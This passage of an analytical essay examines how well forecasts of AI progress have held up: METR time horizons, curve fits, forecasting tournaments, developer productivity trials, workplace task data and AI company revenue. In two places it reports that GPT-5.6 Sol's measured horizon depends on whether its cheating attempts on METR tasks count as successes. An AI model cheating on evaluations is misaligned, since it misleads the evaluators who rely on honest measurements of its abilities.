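Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached a different result by fitting an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, the last released in November 2025. The curve's turning point, after which growth slows, was 6 June 2025. Its average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential curve.

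That comparison gives the S-curve an advantage unrelated to forecasting, because the S-curve has an extra parameter and both errors were measured on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues also measured errors in minutes, whereas METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. In minutes, a few recent models with long horizons dominate the result, and being wrong by a factor of ten about GPT-2, whose horizon was a few seconds, adds almost nothing to the total error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they consider both the S-curve and exponential growth plausible.

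Unless METR's measurements are badly wrong, the simple S-curve has failed, because later models have passed the ceiling it implies. An S-curve reaches half its final height at its turning point, which for this curve is in June 2025. With an average squared error of 27, the curve must pass fairly close to the 94 minutes METR had measured for o3, from April 2025, and the 109 minutes for Grok 4, from July. It was therefore at roughly 100 minutes in June, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes. METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last model in the data, is well above that. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the bottom of the confidence interval, 5 hours, is above it.

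Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to dismiss. It treats a model's horizon as a product of two abilities, each with its own S-curve:

$$h = \gamma_1 \, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ is the ability of the base model, and $r$ is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models that don't use it. The constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the size of each contribution. The fit puts the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. On this account, reasoning arrived just as base models were levelling off, and the overlap made growth look exponential. Anyone who extends the exponential is then assuming that another breakthrough of similar size will arrive in time. Ge and colleagues prove that multiplying several staggered S-curves can produce such a pattern, followed by a plateau after the last turning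 point, but their proof doesn't establish whether reasoning is the last of these curves.

Other analysts expect growth to slow without reaching a ceiling. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* suggests that growth will return to its earlier pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Growth could also speed up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's own capability index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

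The two-part model and METR's exponential give similar projections until about 3 July 2026, so only later results can distinguish them. Both projections may already have been too low by then. Starting from the last model in the data, which had a time horizon of 173 minutes, a 196-day doubling time gives only about six and a half hours by July, but METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February.

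The later evidence tends to support continued growth, but METR's tasks were too short to measure it well. Its June figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours by its standard method, which could suggest the start of a plateau, but other ways of counting the model's cheating gave 71 hours or more. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update found some capabilities still improving exponentially, but weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that models designed were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Exponential growth on tasks with checkable answers may therefore be a poor guide to scores on tests of judgement.

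Part of the dispute concerns the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, so whether progress appears exponential or stalled depends on the measure. The same models rise in a straight line on the Epoch index and exponentially in time horizon. When METR added Anthropic's Mythos preview to its chart in May 2026, many people saw a dramatic jump, but Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, noted that the model was not far off the trend on the Epoch index. Fithian also found that the step from 30 minutes to 5 hours is harder than the step from 3 minutes to 30. If the doubling time stayed constant across both steps, progress in overcoming difficulty would have sped up.

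A question about the next time horizon or index value fixes the scale, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one but still has to decide how much past data to use. In 2025, that decision alone changed the forecast time horizon from two and a half hours to more than eight for a model nine months away.

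## Does short-term accuracy show who is right about the longer term?

Two people can agree about the next time horizon and still differ by decades about when AI will do all human work. So far, forecasters' short-term records have given little indication of which of them to believe.

### Early and late expectations in the AI Digest survey

Respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 also predicted when machines would outperform human workers at every task ("high-level machine intelligence"). Epoch AI compared the accuracy of the two halves of the sample on the five benchmark questions, using scores where higher is better.

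| Expected high-level machine intelligence | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | −0.014 | +0.023 |
| After 2030 | +0.059 | +0.088 |

These gaps are tiny compared with the eight-point range of individual scores. A t-test on the means gave p = 0.39, meaning that if the two groups were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. That figure probably understates the role of luck, because the test counts each respondent as independent evidence, although they all forecast the same five numbers. People who expected machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so slightly faster or slower progress that year would have moved their scores together.

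The two groups' views weren't very far apart, either. Since 90% of respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2040, about four-fifths of the "late" group expected it in the 2030s. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, once had a median of about 2031 for human-level AI, which would have put him in the late group. The survey included few people who expect high-level machine intelligence to take many decades.

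People with long timelines don't necessarily make low benchmark forecasts either. Epoch contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that such AI is several decades away. One crucial difference is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress towards it. The machine-learning problems in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research can involve millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. Two people could both forecast that models will master RE-Bench within a year, and get the same score for it, even if one expects automated research within two years and the other thinks it is 20 years off.

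### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly to find out whether short-term accuracy is associated with particular views about the long term. Participants forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, over periods from a few years to the end of the century. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part in four stages of individual work and group discussion over four months, and stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

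By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual results of four AI tests.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
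| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so than experts. But both overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

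Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The experts' better AI forecasts may therefore reflect knowledge of AI, or just a tendency to expect fast technological progress, which improved their forecasts on AI but worsened them on hydrogen.

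Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still didn't beat the formula that extended the trend.

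The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of several risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the least accurate quarter.

This could mean that skill over three years has nothing to do with beliefs about 2100. It could also mean that 38 questions measure skill too poorly to reveal a connection. If $r$ is the true correlation between skill and a risk estimate, and $R$ is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that comes from skill and not luck, the correlation that researchers should expect to see is

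$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R}$$

If the true correlation is 0.3 but skill accounts for only a fifth of the variation, the expected observed correlation is 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to reach significance, so the study would probably miss the link. Even a clear correlation would show only what good short-term forecasters believe about 2100, since nobody can yet check whether they are right.

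The next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. That question is much closer to the long-term dispute than a score on MATH, but it will be only one outcome.

### How many questions would be enough?

Suppose Dana correctly calls 80% of yes-or-no questions in the long run, and a scorer wants to show that she is better than a typical forecaster, who gets 65%. If the questions are independent, the standard error of her success rate over $n$ questions is

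$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n}} = \frac{0.4}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The gap of 15 points equals two standard errors when $n$ is about 28. Even then, Dana has roughly an even chance of falling short, because her result will be below 80% about half the time. If the scorer has to estimate the other forecaster's long-run rate from a separate set of questions, each forecaster needs about 69 questions.

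Questions about AI are rarely independent. A single model release can move several benchmarks at once, as o3 did with SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, and so make the same person right or wrong on all of them. If each pair of Dana's results has a correlation of $\rho$, her $n$ questions carry as much information as this number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

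With 28 questions and a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent questions is 28 / 9.1, or about three. Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$, which is 3.3 here. The five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey would count as 2.3 independent questions at that correlation. The tournament's 38 questions cover several fields and should be less closely related, but an average correlation of just 0.05 would reduce their effective number to about 13.

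Treating correlated outcomes as independent can make weak evidence look strong. The experts gave the olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who initially trusted both groups equally could reasonably take that as odds of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour, at least on AI progress. Multiplying the ratios for all four AI tests gives 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models probably explains all four outcomes, and if so, the right figure is much closer to the odds from a single test.

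A scorer can get more information by spreading questions over several years and over outcomes with different causes, and by choosing questions on which the rival camps disagree. If both camps give an event a 70% chance, the outcome can't favour either. The difficulty is finding near-term questions on which people disagree for the same reason that they disagree about the longer term.

### Working back from a long-term claim

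Forecasters can find such questions by starting with the long-term claim and asking what would have to happen first. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, did this in November 2025 for a prediction Anthropic had made to the US government that March. The company expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines.

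Anthropic's prediction had to be made more specific before anyone could check it. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt takes it to mean AI that can do practically all AI research, most scientific research that people can do remotely, and the vast majority of remote office jobs. He would count it as false if AI systems clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording ranged from "we expect" to "could emerge", so he assumed that Anthropic put the probability at about 50%, while he put it at 6%.

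Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by about September 2025. That date had passed, and Greenblatt thinks the prediction didn't come true, but he also considers it a poor test. Anthropic's staff reported working only 20–40% faster even though AI was probably writing most of their code.

He therefore built a timeline from *AI 2027*, assuming that Anthropic expected a similar path. In that scenario, AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that real systems in October 2025 were at the scenario's June 2025 level, 27 months before that point. Reaching the same point by March 2027 allowed only 17 months, so he compressed the remaining events into about 60% of the time and adjusted some by judgement.

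The table gives the main steps. An "engineers' speedup" of 2, for example, means the company gains as much as it would if its research engineers did all their work twice as fast. Greenblatt guessed that AI could handle tasks inside a company about half as long as METR's 50% time horizon, so the last column doubles the task length to estimate that horizon, counting a day as eight hours.

| Date | Engineers' speedup | Engineering tasks AI usually completes | Equivalent METR horizon |
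|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 (start) | 1.3 | 1.5 hours | 3 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 | One day | 16 hours |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 | Two weeks | 160 hours |
| September 2026 | About 5 | Many months | Over 1,000 hours |
| December 2026 | n/a | Practically all research engineering | n/a |
| February 2027 | n/a | Practically all AI research | n/a |

Greenblatt himself expected December 2026 to look like the March row. In a LessWrong comment under *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he said that he expected time horizons to double roughly every 5.5 months, while the timeline he had built for Anthropic required doublings in under a month. The two forecasts therefore diverge within months, which makes the milestones far more useful than the average benchmark question.

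He also stated in advance how he would react. If the June milestones came true, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to about 15%. Bayes' rule shows what this implies. With $A$ for powerful AI arriving on time and $M$ for the June milestones being met,

$$\frac{P(A \mid M)}{P(A)} = \frac{P(M \mid A)}{P(M)} = \frac{15}{6} = 2.5$$

If he gave the milestones a 5% chance overall, he must have given them only a 12.5% chance even assuming that powerful AI arrives on time. He thought that such an early arrival would probably need a breakthrough, which could come after June, and this helps explain the low figure. With these numbers, missing the milestones would lower his estimate that powerful AI arrives on time only from 6% to about 5.5%.

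A miss should matter much more to someone who expects steady progress. For example, if they give powerful AI a 50% chance, and think the June milestones are 80% likely if it is coming and 5% likely if it isn't, a miss should lower their 50% to about 17%. So the test is informative only for people who expect progress to follow that path, and Anthropic never endorsed these milestones. Greenblatt wished the company had published its own.

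### Where the milestones stand in November 2026

AI systems came close to the timeline's task length for March, as METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours. They appear to have missed the task length for June by a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Sol reaches 160 hours only if its cheating attempts count as successes. By November, according to press reports, the best models could do tasks about a working week long. If that means a horizon of around 40 hours, they had reached only a small fraction of what the timeline required by September.

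The speedup milestones are harder to judge, because the evidence is inside the company. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the report's main conclusion that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Infobae reports that METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, also with much uncertainty.

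Taken at face value, those figures mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Greenblatt had estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only 1.7 times as fast. By his conversion, the engineers' speedup would already be above ten, more than twice the September milestone. The conversion may be wrong, since AI could also be helping with parts of research other than engineering. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their speedup as high as 12, but METR regards those answers as very weak evidence.

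Automation is further behind Greenblatt's timeline, in which AI does practically all research engineering next month. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Even Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, which thezvi quotes, puts near-full automation of the company's research at the end of 2027, about ten months later than Greenblatt's timeline does.

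Progress has nevertheless been faster than Greenblatt expected. He forecast a METR horizon of about 16 hours for December, and thezvi notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Greenblatt had said that if the result fell between the two timelines, he would move towards earlier dates and Anthropic should probably move towards later ones. The prediction remains open until July 2027.

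## How far do test scores predict usefulness at work?

A common problem is that a forecaster can predict a test score correctly and still greatly overestimate how much time the system will save its users. Greenblatt gives an extreme example, estimating that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only 1.7 times as fast.

### From a passed test to time saved

Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real work, which starts with the use of automatic marking. Automatic marking limits the form a solution can take and rules out much of the work that calls for value judgements. METR's tasks also involve no interaction with other autonomous agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or penalise mistakes heavily.

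Witkin seems to go too far in concluding that METR's results give almost no information about whether AI will replace large numbers of knowledge workers. A low score is informative, because a model that can't fix a tidy, self-contained program is unlikely to fix one that depends on a colleague's unwritten plans. A high score is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show how the model would cope with the difficulties that the test left out.

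A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. Marcus calls it a low bar and complains that there are no data for 95% or 99%. METR's fitted curve gives rough estimates for both. For the earlier example of a model with a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, it implies a 95% chance of success only on tasks of about 13 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of less than two and a half minutes.

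METR made a similar point in 2025 about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour but could reliably complete only tasks of up to a few minutes. METR thought this helped explain why models with superhuman scores on many benchmarks weren't much help in people's daily work. Horizon estimates for very high success rates are uncertain, though, partly because some tasks are faulty.

People also have to write instructions and check the results. Suppose a job takes someone 60 minutes by hand. With AI, they spend 5 minutes on instructions and 10 on checking, and if the answer is wrong they throw it away and do the job themselves. Their average time in minutes is

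$$T = 15 + 60(1-p)$$

The average time is 45 minutes at a 50% success rate, 27 minutes at 80%, and about 16 minutes at 98%. If checking takes 30 minutes instead of 10, the average at 50% success rises to 65 minutes, which is longer than the person would have taken without AI. Any errors the person misses will add more time later.

Finally, speeding up one part of a job doesn't shorten the rest. If AI makes a fraction $f$ of the work $s$ times faster, the whole job becomes faster by

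$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

This is known as Amdahl's law. If half the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. Even if that half took no time, the whole would be only twice as fast. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of AI, predicts that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. Computing power also limits how fast research can go.

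### METR's trials with open-source developers

In early 2025 METR measured uplift directly. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers recorded how long the tasks took. METR also collected forecasts before the results were known, and its 2025 paper on the trial compares them with the outcome.

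| Estimate | Change in time per task with AI | Equivalent uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.64 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.32 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 1.25 |
| Measured result | +19% | 0.84 |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured increase in time taken was 2% to 39%, so all the forecasts were wrong about the direction as well as the size. After doing the work, the developers still believed AI had made them faster. This is a reason to doubt self-reports of uplift, even from people with long experience of the job.

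The result applies to developers working on projects they know well. METR bases its time horizons on how long newcomers take, and newcomers have more to gain from a system that can navigate unfamiliar code. The models in the trial were also much weaker than today's.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports results from more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, objects to online posts that present the 18% reduction as an established productivity gain, because METR considers the data unreliable.

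The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

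This kind of selection can make a large effect look small. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for four but makes no difference to the other six. AI therefore saves 20% of the total time. If the developer withholds three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the measured saving on the remaining seven is 7%.

METR thinks that its estimates are probably too low for this reason, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. But it calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also struggled to say how long they had spent on each task, because they worked on something else while they waited.

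METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. In response to one version of the value question, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The first trial was under way in March 2025 and found a slowdown, although it involved different people and measured time instead of value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey,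 possibly because they remembered that result.

The forecast for March 2027 will be hard to score. Another survey could show whether people still report the gains they expected, but not whether the gains are real.

### Code written and software released

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of self-reports. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub with records of their AI use. It estimated how three generations of tools affected commits, the individual changes developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code as someone types raised commits by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with agents that work on their own.

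The gains were much smaller later in the process. While commits rose by 180%, the number of projects rose by 50% and releases, the versions that developers publish for others to use, rose by 30%. On four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. This may be because people have no more time for apps than before, so new apps can only take users from existing ones.

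Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to weak links, meaning that the human steps in the process hold back the automated ones. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and a value well below 1 means that more of one is of little use without more of the other. As an illustration, suppose output $Y$ depends equally on coding $C$ and on other human work $H$, such as deciding what to build and testing it. With an elasticity of 0.25, a standard formula gives

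$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If both inputs start at 1 and coding rises by 180%, to 2.8, output rises by 24%. Unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption, but the 24% result is close to the 30% increase in releases. The study wasn't randomised, though, and developers who adopt new tools early may differ from similar-looking developers who don't.

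Review is one human step that can cause such a bottleneck. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed a company before and after it introduced what they call a "2x mandate". At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers were producing 1.8 times as many pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before adding them to the product. But the typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

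The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If the company's total output rose 1.8-fold, there were about 58 changes without human review after the mandate for every 11 before it. The company kept up with the extra code largely by skipping human review.

So far this doesn't seem to have caused a large increase in bad code. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, rose 1.4-fold per developer, more slowly than pull requests as a whole. But developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and some faults take a long time to show up.

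Pull requests labelled as AI-written also received about 9% more human comments and took 22% longer from start to finish than the same author's other changes of similar size. He and colleagues caution that these changes may have been harder, so AI may not have caused the delay.

A large increase in code can still indicate considerable uplift. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, put this figure into several economic models and found that, under each, coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Kwa assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before 2025. If AI systems write longer code for the same result, the true uplift is lower. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

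### Tests built from paid work

A test can also use work that someone has already paid for. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's write-up, *Remote Labor Index*, professionals spent over 6,000 hours on the projects, an average of at least 25 hours each, and the work was worth more than $140,000.

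An AI agent attempts each project from start to finish. Human evaluators compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the standard as quality that a paying client would accept.

The best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, when the test came out. By July 2026 the record was 16.1%, or about 39 projects, set by Anthropic's Fable 5 according to The Decoder. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The record had risen more than sixfold in eight months, but the best system still failed on about five projects out of six. By then, the same companies' models were close to the limits of METR's tasks. Those tasks are mostly in software and related fields, while many of the projects in this test involve drawings,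 3D models or sound.

The index can also understate how useful a system is. It counts a floor plan as a failure even if a professional could correct it in half an hour and it might have saved a week of work. But Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that high scores on this test and two similar ones would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. The projects are well defined and largely self-contained, while working architects also have to find out what the client wants. They do expect AI to become more useful as scores on these tests improve.

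### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at tasks set by the companies' own researchers. For OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier examined tasks that researchers had given to coding agents, estimated how long a person would need for each and judged whether the agent had succeeded. The report left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. More than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

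According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the success rate of agents working on their own rose between March and October 2026 from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

In November, *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, used the companies' data to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google. He says METR-style horizons projected from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, he puts the gap at more than 100-fold. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% task length grew much more slowly from June to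 October than either the index projections or the scenario implied.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. METR's curve has two unknowns, the 50% horizon and the steepness, so two success rates are enough to solve for both. For task length, the table uses the geometric midpoint of each group's range, 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
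| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for the 80% horizon matches Naam's, although he had adjusted his upwards to allow for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible tasks. The growth rate at that level also supports him, since the horizon rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 19 months. But the 50% horizon in the same data doubled about every five months, close to the pace on public benchmarks. The two rates differ because agents improved most on long tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. Whether progress looks slow therefore depends on the success rate chosen.

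The 80% values are fragile because they come from extending the curve to tasks far shorter than any in the table. For example, a slightly lower success rate on the longest tasks in October, 33% instead of 35%, would have lengthened the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to 24.

The benchmark horizons in Naam's comparison are uncertain too. His ratios imply 80% horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's, but these are projected from the index, not measured by METR. OpenAI's 16 minutes is about a twelfth of the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for Anthropic's Mythos preview, an older model.

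Part of that gap comes from whose time the two sources count. METR counts the time of a newcomer to the project, and Naam accepts that an expert can be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's September report describes its measure only as the time a human would take. If its classifier estimates the time experienced researchers would take, 16 minutes could equal as much as 2 hours 40 minutes for a newcomer. That would nearly close the gap with the Mythos measurement and reduce the gap with Naam's projection to about threefold. Naam notes that *AI 2027* also used METR's kind of task length and warned that real work could differ.

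The tasks also differ, because METR gives every model the same set while OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in which tasks researchers choose may explain part of the rise in success. Such changes could also hide progress if researchers give better agents harder tasks of the same length.

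Success also varies greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. A single task length for all of this work doesn't show which kinds are nearly ready to automate.

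Google's figure is harder to interpret because, as Naam says, it covers only one period and so can't show a trend. But the company's general conclusions match his. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest flagship model, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but finds that some parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved.

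Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason not to treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can give an agent without supervision. It is much weaker evidence about how useful agents are, because people can steer them, correct their work or try again. In an OpenAI survey described by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer equipped with a 2024 model. The median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep coding agents for three months. METR's first trial is a reason to doubt such answers, and OpenAI's researchers also complain about low-quality output that needs close review.

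They use the agents heavily anyway. In October the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, twice what METR paid its developers for eight hours' work in 2025. A firm paying those prices would need to weigh them against the time saved.

Evidence from finished code is more favourable to the agents. Epoch AI studied the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had three leading AI models estimate how long an experienced developer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work on a small but growing share of days. A day's total can combine many short tasks that a person supervised, so an engineer can produce several days' work in one day with agents that rarely finish a day-long task alone.

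## How well have revenue, adoption and jobs been forecast?

AI that saves people time should eventually affect how much companies spend on it, how many workers use it and perhaps how many people have jobs. Forecasters have made predictions for specific dates about all three. They have been most surprised so far by how much revenue AI companies earn.

### The revenue forecast for 2025

Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that the median of their 317 forecasts was $16 billion. The actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Only 64 of the 111 valid 80% intervals (57.7%) contained it, the lowest coverage among the seven questions for which Epoch reports coverage.

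One possible reason the median forecast was too low is that the starting figure respondents saw, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, so the starting figure should have been about $6.4 billion, even without xAI. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure respondents saw, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been $21.8 billion. The result would then have been 1.4 times the forecast instead of 1.9 times, which would have removed about half of the error on a logarithmic scale. This assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they were shown instead of starting from their own estimate.

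Another possibility is that people forecast the year's actual revenue instead of December's revenue times twelve. At first sight this explains the whole miss. If annualized revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, actual revenue for the year, in billions of dollars, was about

$$\frac{30.4 - 6.4}{\ln(30.4/6.4)} \approx 15.4$$

which is very close to the median forecast. Ajeya Cotra admits in Planned Obsolescence that she misread the question in this way. She predicted $17 billion, and the companies' total revenue for 2025 came out close to that. But she decided that the match was a coincidence, because she must have reached her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was already annualized. Eli Lifland makes the same point about respondents in general. Epoch also read the 33 written explanations and found nine that clearly referred to annualized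 revenue, two that clearly referred to the full year and 22 that were too vague to tell. Misreading was probably a minor cause.

Many respondents underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it rose about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion. Epoch notes that respondents expected far too little revenue even though they were probably more optimistic about near-term AI progress than almost anyone else. Cotra was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue, which she calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

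She may be repeating the error. She describes her forecast of $110 billion for December 2026 as roughly a fivefold increase, in line with her best guess for growth in 2025. But $110 billion is only 3.6 times her starting figure of $30.5 billion, about the same multiple as in her failed forecast for 2025. A fivefold increase would be about $152 billion.

### The forecast of public concern

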